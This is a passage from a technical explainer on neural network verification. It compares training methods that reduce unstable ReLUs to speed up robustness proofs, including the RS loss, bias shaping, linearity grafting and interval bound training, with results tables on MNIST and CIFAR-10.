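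(z + 2) + (−z + 2) = 2 + 2 = 4.

The output is 4 for every input.

The improved rule replaces each certainly active ReLU with its affine formula in terms of the previous layer, so that terms can cancel, and uses intervals for the other ReLUs. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input. On the two-input network from the first section, this gives the exact minimum margin of 0.7 at ε = 0.4, where ordinary intervals gave −0.1. At ε = 0.7 both ReLUs are unstable, so nothing can cancel and the bound is −0.5, the same as with ordinary intervals.

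The tighter bounds take more time and memory to compute. Bounding layer k takes a number of matrix products proportional to k, so the total for all layers grows with the square of the depth. Training on CIFAR-10 used batches of 16 images with the improved rule and 128 with the ordinary one.

The errors build up in the later layers. The table gives the average number of unstable ReLUs per image in the MNIST network at ε = 0.1, after the three measures above but without the RS loss. The verifier's count may also be slightly too high, because it uses linear-programming bounds.

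| Bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 |
| Improved intervals | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 |
| Ordinary intervals | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 |

Without the RS loss in training, the improved intervals overcount by 37% in the third layer and the ordinary ones by 120%. With the RS loss, the overcounts are 29% and 128%. The third layer is small, so over the whole network without the RS loss the overcounts are only about 4% and 15%. At ε = 0.3 the two rules differ less, with overcounts of 13% and 18% in the third layer.

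### Results in five settings

Xiao and colleagues tested the RS loss on the baseline's small architecture, at three radii on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. The control networks had adversarial training, ℓ1-regularisation and both kinds of pruning. The "+RS" networks added the RS loss, computed with improved intervals. Its weight was chosen separately for each setting and was about 0.0001 on MNIST and ten to twenty times larger on CIFAR-10. To save time on CIFAR-10, they used the loss only for the last fifth of training. The verifier had 120 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

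| Setting | Network | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time | Clean | PGD | Verifier's upper bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Control | 278 | 6.43 s | 98.94% | 95.12% | 94.45% | 91.58% |
| | +RS | 101 | 0.49 s | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Control | 198 | 9.41 s | 98.40% | 93.14% | 90.71% | 86.45% |
| | +RS | 108 | 1.13 s | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.98% | 89.79% |
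| MNIST, 0.3 | Control | 161 | 11.80 s | 97.75% | 91.64% | 83.83% | 77.99% |
| | +RS | 102 | 2.78 s | 97.33% | 92.05% | 81.70% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Control | 360 | 21.75 s | 64.64% | 51.58% | 50.23% | 45.53% |
| | +RS | 234 | 13.50 s | 61.12% | 49.92% | 47.79% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Control | 666 | 82.91 s | 50.69% | 31.28% | 33.46% | 7.09% |
| | +RS | 54 | 22.33 s | 40.45% | 26.78% | 22.74% | 20.27% |

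The verifier's upper bound is the share of images for which it found no adversarial example, including those on which it ran out of time.

On MNIST, the loss term raised certified accuracy by about three points at each radius and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy under PGD stayed the same or rose slightly. At ε = 0.1 the verifier left 2.87% of images undecided on the control network but only 0.05%, or five images, on the +RS network, so the +RS network's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. PGD was a weak attack at ε = 0.3, where the range is similarly narrow. It failed on 92.05% of images, but at most 81.70% were robust.

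On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.5. The verifier could already prove robustness for most of the images on which the control network might have been robust, so faster proofs could certify few additional images.

The number of unstable ReLUs explains differences in solve time within each setting much better than differences between settings. The three MNIST networks trained with the RS loss all have 101 to 108 unstable ReLUs, but the average solve time rises almost sixfold from the smallest radius to the largest. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has only half as many, yet the solver took 45 times as long as on MNIST at ε = 0.1. According to Xiao and colleagues, solve time also depends on the total number of variables, which depends on sparsity. Margins closer to zero may be another reason for the differences.

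### How large the speedup is

On MNIST, the RS loss made verification 13, 8 and 4 times faster at the three radii tested, with the largest gain at the smallest radius. On CIFAR-10, the speedups were 1.6 and 3.7 times.

These ratios cover only solve time. Xiao and colleagues chose it because it relates directly to the verification task, but someone who wants a proof also has to wait for the build. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the build took 9.6 seconds on the control network and 5.0 on the +RS network, so the total fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, about a factor of three. With build time included, the speedup is 2.4 to 3 on MNIST, and 1.3 and 2.6 on CIFAR-10. However, the time limit reduces the measured speedup, because an image that would have taken ten hours on the control network counts as 120 seconds.

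A larger weight on the RS loss gives much larger speedups. Among six MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 that differed only in this weight, the one with a weight of 0.0005 had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one without the loss, and the solver was 65 times faster. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point, which roughly doubled the number of errors, since the network without the loss misclassified only about 1% of the test images. With a weight of 0.00012, the value in the table, only five images were still undecided, so the extra speed could add little certified accuracy to make up for these errors.

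The gains also depend on the improved intervals. Xiao and colleagues trained a second set of +RS networks with ordinary intervals, which add little to training time. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, certified accuracy was almost the same, 94.32%. At 0.2 and 0.3 it was 85.54% and 76.70%, lower than for the control networks, which also had fewer unstable ReLUs. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 it was 44.44%, again below the control. So their claim that the RS loss raised certified accuracy in every setting holds only for improved intervals. Penalising stable ReLUs by mistake may be the cause, although an overcount of a few dozen neurons seems small for such a difference.

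### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The most striking number in the results is the rise in certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more proofs within 120 seconds. But clean accuracy fell by ten points in the same step, and so did the verifier's upper bound on robust accuracy. Their figures allow a full account of where the test images went:

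| Outcome | Control | +RS |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 49.31% | 59.55% |
| Classified correctly, but the verifier found an adversarial example | 17.23% | 17.71% |
| Undecided after 120 seconds | 26.37% | 2.47% |
| Proved robust | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The share of undecided images fell by about 24 points. The share proved robust rose by 13 points, and the share misclassified without any attack rose by ten. These are net changes, and individual images may have moved between the groups in other ways. Still, the table shows that the RS loss produced a different and less accurate classifier, as well as letting the verifier finish on more images.

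We can't tell from the proofs whether the +RS network is more or less robust than the control. The control's true robust accuracy lies between 7.09%, its certified accuracy, and 31.28%, its accuracy under PGD, which is a tighter upper limit here than the verifier's. The +RS network's lies between 20.27% and 22.74%, so the control's could be higher or lower. The control is probably more robust, because PGD overstated the +RS network's robust accuracy by 4.0 to 6.5 points, and a similar error for the control would put its true figure at about 25 to 27%. This is a guess, though, because PGD's error may differ between the two networks.

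The network probably lost accuracy because it had very little flexibility left. The architecture has about 6,200 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, and on an average image only 54 of them could switch, so the network was almost a single affine function inside each box. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs. Their variant with ordinary intervals gives this some support. It had 278 unstable ReLUs, a clean accuracy of 46.19% and a certified accuracy of 18.90%. That is almost six points more clean accuracy and only 1.4 points less certified accuracy, so the variant is probably the better choice for someone who cares about both.

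The RS loss makes existing robustness easier to prove, but that robustness has to come from adversarial training. On MNIST, the network was already robust on many images, and the penalty did little harm. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the control network was robust on fewer than a third of the images, and a penalty strong enough for the proofs to finish damaged the classifier.

### Compared with training on a bound

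Other groups were already training networks to minimise a proven bound on the worst-case loss. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 96.60%, against 94.33% for +RS. Xiao and colleagues claimed the best certified accuracy yet at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. Their comparison lists another network with 82.00% at 0.3, slightly above their 80.68%, but the 82.00% was measured on only 500 images, too few to tell which network is better. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network trained on a linear-relaxation bound had higher clean accuracy (68.28%) and certified accuracy (53.89%) than +RS.

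Soon afterwards, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on plain interval bounds and did better in all these settings, except that they did not beat that linear-relaxation network at 2/255. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST they certified 91.95% of images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they reached a clean accuracy of 49.49% and a certified accuracy of 32.04%, each at least nine points above the +RS network. Their much larger architectures may account for part of the difference. They criticised the RS method for giving no meaningful measure of certified accuracy during training. With RS, you have to run the verifier to learn how many images can be certified, whereas a bound in the loss gives a guaranteed figure at every step.

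Newer methods have surpassed the 2018 results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network mentioned in the first section had a certified accuracy of 64.41%, higher than the clean accuracy of the +RS network.

### Larger networks

A method that removes unstable ReLUs should be most useful on large networks, which have more of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a second architecture with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, which has about ten times as many ReLUs as the first on MNIST. The improved intervals needed too much memory at this size, so they used ordinary intervals. Building each program took so long that they verified only the first 1,000 test images.

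| Setting | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Clean | PGD | Undecided | Certified | Certified, small +RS network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 120 | 157 s | 98.95% | 96.58% | 0.0% | 95.60% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 133 | 171 s | 98.21% | 94.19% | 1.3% | 89.10% | 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 251 | 166 s | 97.54% | 93.25% | 24.1% | 59.60% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 197 | 336 s | 61.41% | 50.61% | 9.6% | 41.40% | 45.93% |
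| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 247 | 402 s | 42.81% | 28.69% | 5.4% | 19.80% | 20.27% |

At ε = 0.1, only 120 of roughly 48,000 ReLUs were unstable on an average image, and the verifier settled all 1,000 images in an average of 0.27 seconds each. Measured with the ordinary intervals, the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 836 to 150 with the RS loss, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 points.

In the other four settings, the large network had higher accuracy than the small one on clean images and under PGD, but lower certified accuracy. The shortfall came mostly from images on which the verifier ran out of time. At ε = 0.3, this happened for almost a quarter of the images.

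The verifier also takes a long time to build the program it solves for each image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this took almost seven minutes per image before solving began. Building the programs for the full test set would have taken more than six weeks on the eight processor cores that Xiao and colleagues used per image. The RS loss does little to shorten the build time, which seems to depend mainly on how the verifier computes its bounds and how many variables the program has.

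### Does it suit any verifier?

Xiao and colleagues describe their method as universal, meaning that it works with a broad range of training procedures and verifiers. They contrast it with methods that train a network for one particular bound. An earlier study tested two such methods, one based on semidefinite relaxation and the other on linear relaxation, and each proved fewer than 10% of images robust on networks trained with the other. An exact verifier avoids this problem because, given enough time, it reaches the right answer however the network was trained.

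The claim is reasonable because stability is a property of the network and the box, and every verification method described so far benefits from it. The same reasoning applies to properties other than robustness, as long as the inputs lie in a limited region.

The experiments are much narrower than the claim. They use one training method, PGD, and one verifier, which Xiao and Tjeng had helped to write. The published code, *relu stable* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019), allows for other verifiers "in theory" but supports only this one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran a newer branch-and-bound verifier on networks trained with the RS loss, and the results varied widely with the dataset and network size (*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, 2024).

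The method also requires retraining the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that techniques of this kind do not verify the original network. If someone has to certify a network already in use, the proof applies only to its retrained replacement, which may classify some images differently.

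## Other ways to reduce the number of unstable neurons

The RS loss works indirectly, because it penalises instability and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty. Later researchers have changed the network more directly, by shifting a neuron's bias, removing the neuron, replacing its ReLU with a linear function, or rewriting the weights after training. A verifier can also look for neurons that become stable during the proof, without changing the network.

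### Shifting biases and removing neurons

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, proposed two methods that pause training every few batches and edit the network. Both start from estimated limits l and u for each neuron's pre-activation. The first method, Bias Shaping, then takes these steps:

1. Rank the unstable neurons by the distance from zero to the nearer of their two limits.
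2. Select a small share of them, 2% or 5% in the experiments, starting with the shortest distances.
3. If u is nearer to zero, subtract u from the neuron's bias, which makes the neuron always inactive. If l is nearer, add |l|, which makes it always active.
4. Resume training, so that the other weights can compensate.

In the two-input network from the first section, both pre-activations range from −0.4 to 2.4 at ε = 0.7. Bias Shaping adds 0.4 to each bias. Both ranges become 0 to 2.8, so both ReLUs are stable and the margin is 2x₁ + 0.3 everywhere in the box. If training then lowers the output bias by 0.8, the margin becomes 2x₁ − 0.5, which is what the original network computed wherever both neurons were active. The minimum is still 0.1, and the proof no longer needs to consider separate cases.

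Shifting a neuron's bias moves its interval but does not narrow it, whereas the RS loss can both move and narrow it. The bias is also the same for every image, so a shift that stabilises a neuron for one image can make it unstable for another.

The second method, Stable Pruning, ranks unstable neurons by u alone. A neuron's output never exceeds u, so if u is only slightly above zero, the neuron contributes little anywhere in the box. Stable Pruning sets the weights and bias of such neurons to zero, and further training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

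Both methods depend on the estimated limits. Xu and colleagues compared six ways to get them:

| Estimator | Source of the limits |
|---|---|
| SDD | Pre-activations at the training images of the current batch |
| SAD | Pre-activations at sampled points in the boxes around those images |
| NIP | Ordinary interval arithmetic |
| SIP | Intervals with symbolic limits, so that terms can cancel |
| ALR | Linear relaxation |
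| ALRo | Linear relaxation with tuned slopes |

The first two check individual points and can miss part of a neuron's range, so they may count an unstable neuron as stable. The other four enclose the whole range, so the only mistake they can make is to count a stable neuron as unstable.

### Which combinations won

Each estimator can guide Bias Shaping, Stable Pruning or the RS loss, which makes 18 combinations. Xu and colleagues used all of them to train fully connected MNIST networks with two and six hidden layers, and most of them to train a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They then ran α,β-CROWN (which includes Beta-CROWN), MN-BaB and nnenum, which had all done well in the 2022 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

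The competition's problems were too easy for the purpose, because 89% of them took less than 30 seconds. Xu and colleagues therefore chose radii near the point where proofs and counterexamples were equally common. They tested each network on 50 problems, made from ten images and five radii, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

Without any loss of clean accuracy, the best combinations let verifiers solve up to 5.9 times as many problems as ordinary training did, and verification ran up to 14 times faster. With a loss of about one percentage point, it ran more than 30 times faster.

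The RS loss from 2018 usually did better than either new method when accuracy had to stay the same. On the two-layer network, the RS loss with ordinary intervals raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points. On the six-layer network, it worked best with symbolic intervals, and the gain was 55 points. Xu and colleagues searched for good settings for their own methods but took the weight of the RS loss from earlier work, so tuning does not explain its advantage. Stable Pruning did best only on the convolutional network, where most neurons were already stable and the gain was about one point. Bias Shaping was useful mainly when some loss of accuracy was acceptable. On the two-layer network, it stabilised another 7% of neurons while lowering accuracy by just over one point.

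Tighter limits were not worth the extra computation. Training with the RS loss and ALRo took more than five times as long as the baseline, and on the convolutional network neither form of linear relaxation was practical with the RS loss. The best results came from SDD, NIP and SIP. SDD doesn't use perturbed images, so even a crude estimate can be enough to guide training.

These figures measure speed, not robustness, because a verifier solves a problem when it finds a proof or a counterexample. Xu and colleagues do not report certified accuracy.

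### Rewarding neurons for consistent behaviour

Sampled points can also enter the loss directly. Liu and colleagues call a neuron consistent between an image x and a neighbour x′ if its pre-activation has the same sign at both. Like the sign product behind the RS loss, this measure jumps between two values and gives no useful gradient. They replaced it with the cosine similarity of a whole layer. If v and v′ are the vectors of the layer's pre-activations at x and x′, this is

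cos(v, v′) = v·v′ / (|v| |v′|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The total consistency is

C(x, x′) = sum over hidden layers of cos(v, v′)/2^r − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the two inputs. r is the layer's rank by size, starting with 1 for the smallest. In a network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, the weights 1/2^r are therefore 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Liu and colleagues constrain large layers less because these layers extract complex features, and constraining them strongly could limit what the network can learn.

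Training minimises the cross-entropy at x minus β·C(x, x′), where β sets the weight of C. An inner PGD attack chooses x′ by minimising C instead of maximising the loss. It takes ten steps of size ε/10 to find the neighbour of x on which the neurons behave least as they do on x.

The method needs no bounds, which makes it simple to add to existing code. It also avoids a weakness of the RS loss, which can fall when a neuron's weights shrink even though the neuron stays as unstable as before, because scaling a whole layer leaves the cosine unchanged. But the cosine depends on the angle between the two vectors, so it does not reliably show whether a neuron has switched. For v = (10, 0.1) and v′ = (10, −0.1) it is 0.9998, although the second neuron has switched from active to inactive. For v = (1, 1) and v′ = (10, 0.1) it is only 0.71, although neither neuron has switched.

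A high value of C also does not prove that neurons are stable, because C compares only two points. In the two-input network at ε = 0.7, one neuron switches off near (0.3, −0.7) and the other near (0.3, 0.7), but no point in the box switches off both, so at least one of these two unstable neurons looks consistent whatever x′ the attack finds. A verifier is needed to establish how many neurons are stable.

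Liu and colleagues measured this with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 MNIST images, allowing 120 seconds for each. They trained every network at ε = 0.3 and tested it at several radii. TRADES, one of the methods compared, is a form of adversarial training that keeps the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. The table gives the share of images proved robust. Its last column gives the share of stable neurons in the consistency-trained network.

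| Network | ε tested | TRADES | PGD training | RS loss | Consistency | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4×4 filters | 0.2 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 92.2% | 64.5% |
| | 0.3 | 29.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% | 60.1% | 47.8% |
| Small, 5×5 filters | 0.2 | 85.6% | 71.3% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 68.0% |
| | 0.3 | 13.3% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 53.9% |
| Large | 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
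| | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |

On the large network, consistency training made it possible to prove robustness for some inputs at ε = 0.2, where the other methods allowed almost no proofs, and its clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of theirs. At ε = 0.3, none of the methods worked. With consistency training, more than half of the neurons were stable, compared with at most 0.1% for the other methods, but almost 23,000 of the network's roughly 48,000 ReLUs were still unstable.

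The comparison with the RS loss is less convincing. Both small networks have 4,804 ReLUs, the same number as the small network of Xiao and colleagues. They certified 80.68% of images at ε = 0.3 with the same time limit and an older verifier, while the RS networks in the table reach 3.9% and 7.0%. The RS networks in the table also have a clean accuracy of about 99%, compared with 97.33% for Xiao and colleagues' network, which suggests that the penalty hardly affected them. Xiao and colleagues also used ℓ1-regularisation and pruning, which may account for much of the difference. The consistency-trained networks do not match Xiao and colleagues' 2018 result either.

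The two losses work better together. When Liu and colleagues trained first with the RS loss and then added the consistency term, the verifier proved about 79% of images robust at ε = 0.3 on both small networks and 38.9% on the large one. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on the small networks and by half a point on the large one.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained at 8/255 with the consistency term had clean accuracy at least four points lower than those trained with any other method, and the verifier still proved no more than 7.5% of images robust at that radius. Liu and colleagues also tuned each method at 2/255 to reach similar clean accuracy. On the smallest network, at about 69% clean accuracy, the verifier proved 92 of 200 images robust with the consistency term and 89 with the RS loss. At 75%, the counts were 66 and 3, so the consistency term helped most when the network had to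 stay accurate.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear units

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces selected ReLUs with a linear function az + b, with the slope a and intercept b learned separately for each neuron. Because the function is linear, a verifier never has to split on these neurons, as with ReLU pruning. Removing a neuron is the special case a = b = 0.

The method starts from an adversarially trained network and has three steps:

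1. Give each neuron two ranks between 0 and 1. The instability rank is high if the neuron is unstable for many images, and the significance rank is high if the network's output depends strongly on the neuron, judged by the size of a gradient.
2. Replace the ReLUs with the highest values of γ × instability − significance. The factor γ falls from 2 to 0 during selection, so that the last choices spare important neurons.
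3. Train the whole network for another 100 epochs, including the new slopes and intercepts.

The table shows the effect of replacing half of all ReLUs. α,β-CROWN computed the certified accuracy on 1,000 images, with 300 seconds for each. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network and data | Unstable, before and after | Certified, before and after | Clean, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
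| 7-layer, MNIST, 0.1 | 31.3%, 5.9% | 0.1%, 82.3% | 99.3%, 98.7% |
| 7-layer, SVHN, 2/255 | 10.8%, 3.1% | 16.7%, 57.8% | 89.7%, 78.8% |
| 4-layer, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15.9%, 5.4% | 37.4%, 50.4% | 80.0%, 74.1% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 19.9%, 6.0% | 0.8%, 38.1% | 76.7%, 60.1% |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 17.8%, 4.3% | 1.3%, 39.1% | 84.9%, 62.2% |

They also grafted a network with 17 million parameters. Before grafting, it had so many unstable neurons that the verifier ran out of memory. Afterwards, the verifier certified 28.3% of images, but clean accuracy had fallen from 90.7% to 62.6%. As with the RS loss, clean accuracy fell slightly on MNIST and sharply on harder data.

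The choice of which neurons to replace matters much more than the learned slopes. On the 7-layer MNIST network, replacing a random half of the ReLUs gave a certified accuracy of only 12.0%. On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, replacing the chosen ReLUs with zero instead of a linear function lowered certified accuracy by only two points and clean accuracy by one. On the 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, selecting by insignificance alone preserved a clean accuracy of 82.4%, but almost no robustness proofs succeeded. Selecting by instability alone gave almost as high a certified accuracy as the combined rule, but clean accuracy was about three points lower.

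Grafting also has the practical drawback that the network mixes two activation functions, so Chen and colleagues had to extend the verifier to handle both. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer methods that leave the architecture unchanged.

### Which ReLUs do the most damage

The selection rule above counts how often a neuron is unstable but does not measure how much it loosens the bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, select neurons by that effect. Their score multiplies the width of a neuron's interval, u − l, by the absolute value of an outgoing weight, and takes the largest product over a sample of images. This is roughly the width the neuron passes on to the next layer in interval arithmetic. They start at the last hidden layer and work backwards, so the score counts only connections to neurons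 they have already selected.

On the network with 17 million parameters, the two rules left almost the same share of neurons unstable, 9.2% with the older rule and 8.8% with the newer one. Clean accuracy was also similar, at 78.7% and 79.6%, but certified accuracy rose from 9.4% to 32.3%. Apparently, a few unstable neurons with wide intervals and large weights can lower certified accuracy more than many others do.

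Han and Kim also replaced the RS loss with a slope loss. It uses s = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, which is near 1 for an almost always active neuron and near 0 for an almost always inactive one. The loss is meant to push s away from ½ in either direction. The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), pushes s only towards 0, so it may contain a misprint. Since s depends on the ratio of the limits and not on their size, a neuron with limits −5 and 4 still gets a usable gradient, while the RS loss gives it almost none.

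The slope loss left fewer neurons unstable than the RS loss, but this did not always improve accuracy. On MNIST, the new selection rule with the slope loss left 0.25% of neurons unstable, compared with 5.05% for the older rule with the RS loss, but certified accuracy was lower, at 81.8% against 95.3%. Accuracy under PGD was also lower, at 86.7% against 97.7%, so the network with fewer unstable neurons was much easier to attack.

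Grafting takes less time than training on bounds but gives lower certified accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Han and Kim reached a clean accuracy of 73.2% and a certified accuracy of 51.6% after 39 minutes of training, without the slope loss. MTL-IBP took 183 minutes and reached 71.5% clean and 57.0% certified accuracy. At 8/255, Han and Kim's best certified accuracy was 21.4%, with a clean accuracy of 49.8%. Gowal and colleagues had reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% with almost the same clean accuracy in 2018, although with larger networks.

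### Rewriting the weights after training

All these methods need further training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, instead make a trained network sparser by solving an optimisation problem. Tjeng and colleagues had found that setting small weights to zero made proofs easier, and had suggested that a more principled method might do the same with less damage to robustness.

The procedure takes a trained network and a set of validation inputs, and treats one layer at a time from first to last. For each layer it looks for new weights and biases with the smallest possible sum of absolute values, subject to three conditions on every validation input:

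- The layer's outputs stay within a chosen distance of the original ones.
- Each ReLU in the layer keeps its state, active or inactive.
- The network still predicts the correct class, if required by a fixed margin.

The original aim is to minimise the number of non-zero weights, but this is hard, so the method minimises the sum of their absolute values, the usual convex substitute. With every ReLU's state fixed, all the constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear program. Liu and colleagues describe the method as mixed-integer programming, but the published version needs no binary variables. It has constraints for every neuron and every validation input, so it may require a lot of computation for large networks.

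The sparser weights let fast verifiers prove more. On fully connected MNIST networks, Baninajjar and colleagues verified up to 76 times as many images as on the originals. The factor was up to 24 for networks that detect epileptic seizures and up to 34 for those that detect irregular heartbeats. The factor of 76 mostly reflects how few images could be verified on the original network. The MNIST test set had only 200 images, so for a single network and radius, the verifier had proved at most two of them on the original.

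The conditions hold for the validation inputs but not for the boxes around them. They preserve the network's predictions on those inputs, but a verifier still has to prove robustness.

### Finding stable neurons during the search

All the methods above change the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* describes VeriStable, a verifier that uses stability but leaves the network unchanged. A neuron that is unstable on the whole box may be stable on the part that remains after a few splits, as in the reversed two-input network in the first section.

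VeriStable looks for such neurons systematically. At selected points in the search, it takes the conditions from all splits so far and picks the undecided neurons with a limit closest to zero. An optimiser tightens the limit nearer zero and, if the neuron is still unstable, the other one. If a limit reaches zero, the neuron is stable in this branch and everything below it. Each neuron stabilised this way halves the number of remaining combinations. The procedure takes a noticeable share of the running time. It succeeds most often early in the search, when it also saves the most work.

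The developers tested it on 51 hard MNIST problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The basic verifier solved 4. Adding stabilisation alone raised this to 6, and processing many branches in parallel without stabilisation raised it to 14. Both together solved 38, and adding restarts, which abandon an unpromising search but keep the information gained from it, brought the total to 48. Stabilisation leaves fewer branches in the search tree, so processing a fixed number in parallel covers a larger share of the tree.

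VeriStable also solved more of these problems than α,β-CROWN, which solved 40. But the developers had excluded from the set every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds, which puts those two at a disadvantage. On the standard competition benchmarks in the same study, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

### Making stable neurons unstable

Most of the evidence that instability slows proofs comes from comparing networks that usually also differ in weights, accuracy and margins. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing its output for any input.

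It picks a stable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, and a number τ between those limits. Two new neurons compute ReLU(z − τ) and ReLU(τ − z), and a third combines them:

ReLU( ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ ) = ReLU(z).

The difference of the first two terms is always z − τ, so the third neuron returns the same value as the original. But z − τ changes sign inside the box, so both new neurons are unstable. In Li and Nguyen's example, z lies between 3 and 7 and τ is 4.5, so z − τ runs from −1.5 to 2.5.

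This is a deliberate version of the cancelling pair that made the two-input network harder to verify, and it loosens the bounds in the same way. At z = 4.5 both new neurons output zero, but the triangle relaxation allows each to be as high as 0.94, so the combined value can be anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44.

On fully connected MNIST networks, verification became more than five times slower on average. On convolutional and residual networks, some problems that had taken less than 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes such altered networks among its benchmarks and allows three times as long for them.

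The original and altered networks have the same accuracy, margins and adversarial examples, so none of these can explain the slowdown. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The experiment does not isolate instability completely, because each altered layer also gains neurons and the network becomes one layer deeper. Choosing τ just below l would provide a control, since this would add the same neurons but leave them all stable.

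The number of unstable neurons also overstates the extra work. In Li and Nguyen's example, the number rises from two to four, and they count 16 possible combinations instead of 4. But z − τ and τ − z can never both be positive, so at most about half of the 16 can occur, and a verifier that uses this fact needs only one split for each new pair.

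## Training on interval bounds and keeping it from collapsing

The training methods described so far leave the proof until after training. The alternative is to compute a bound on the worst case at every training step and minimise that bound.

In 2018 Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that computes with sets of possible values instead of single values, and "differentiable" means training can backpropagate through the computation. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) describes a later version that trained a provably robust 34-layer network. Gowal and colleagues used only the simplest kind of set, the interval, and changed the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule. Current methods build on their version.

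### From a box to a loss

The interval rules from the first section turn the box around an image into a lower bound on the margin for each wrong class. Call these bounds q₁, q₂ and so on. The certified loss is the usual cross-entropy with the bounds in place of the margins:

L_cert = log(1 + e^(−q₁) + e^(−q₂) + …).

Cross-entropy falls as any margin rises, so L_cert is never below the worst-case loss. If L_cert is below log 2, about 0.69, every margin bound is positive and the network is provably robust at that image.

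In the two-input network from the first section, at the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, the margin is 1.5 without a perturbation and 0.7 in the worst case. Its interval bound is −0.1. The corresponding losses are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.74. With more than two classes, L_cert can be loose for another reason, because it combines the lowest margin for each wrong class, and these minima may occur at different points in the box.

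One training step then looks like this:

1. Take the current radius ε and a weight κ between 0 and 1 from a schedule.
2. Run the unaltered images through the network and compute the ordinary loss, L_clean.
3. Put an interval of radius ε around every input value and carry the intervals through all layers except the last.
4. Combine the last layer with the margins and compute the bound for each wrong class.
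5. Compute L_cert and the total loss, κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_cert.
6. Backpropagate through both computations and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 4 take about as much computation as two more passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 3.5 seconds for interval training. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and a method based on linear relaxation took two minutes.

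### Merging the last layer with the margin

Subtracting the wrong class's score from the correct class's before applying the last hidden layer's intervals gives a tighter bound on the margin than bounding each score separately, because both scores depend on the same neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single neuron h between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 3h and the wrong class scores 2h. The margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1. If the scores are bounded separately, the lowest correct score is 3 and the highest wrong score is 4, so the lower bound on the margin is 3 − 4 = −1.

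Step 4 avoids this by subtracting the weights before it computes the interval. If w_y and w_i are the last layer's weights for the correct class and for class i, and r contains the radii of the last hidden layer, the radius of the margin falls from

(|w_y| + |w_i|)·r  to  |w_y − w_i|·r,

which is never larger.

In Gowal and colleagues' tests on MNIST at ε = 0.4, merging raised the median certified accuracy over ten training runs from 74.3% to 75.1% for a small network and by less than 0.1 points for a large one. Replacing DiffAI's softplus loss, which penalises each wrong class separately, with cross-entropy had a larger effect. Without merging, this change raised the median by 4.4 points for the small network and 1.9 points for the large one.

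### Why the ReLUs become stable

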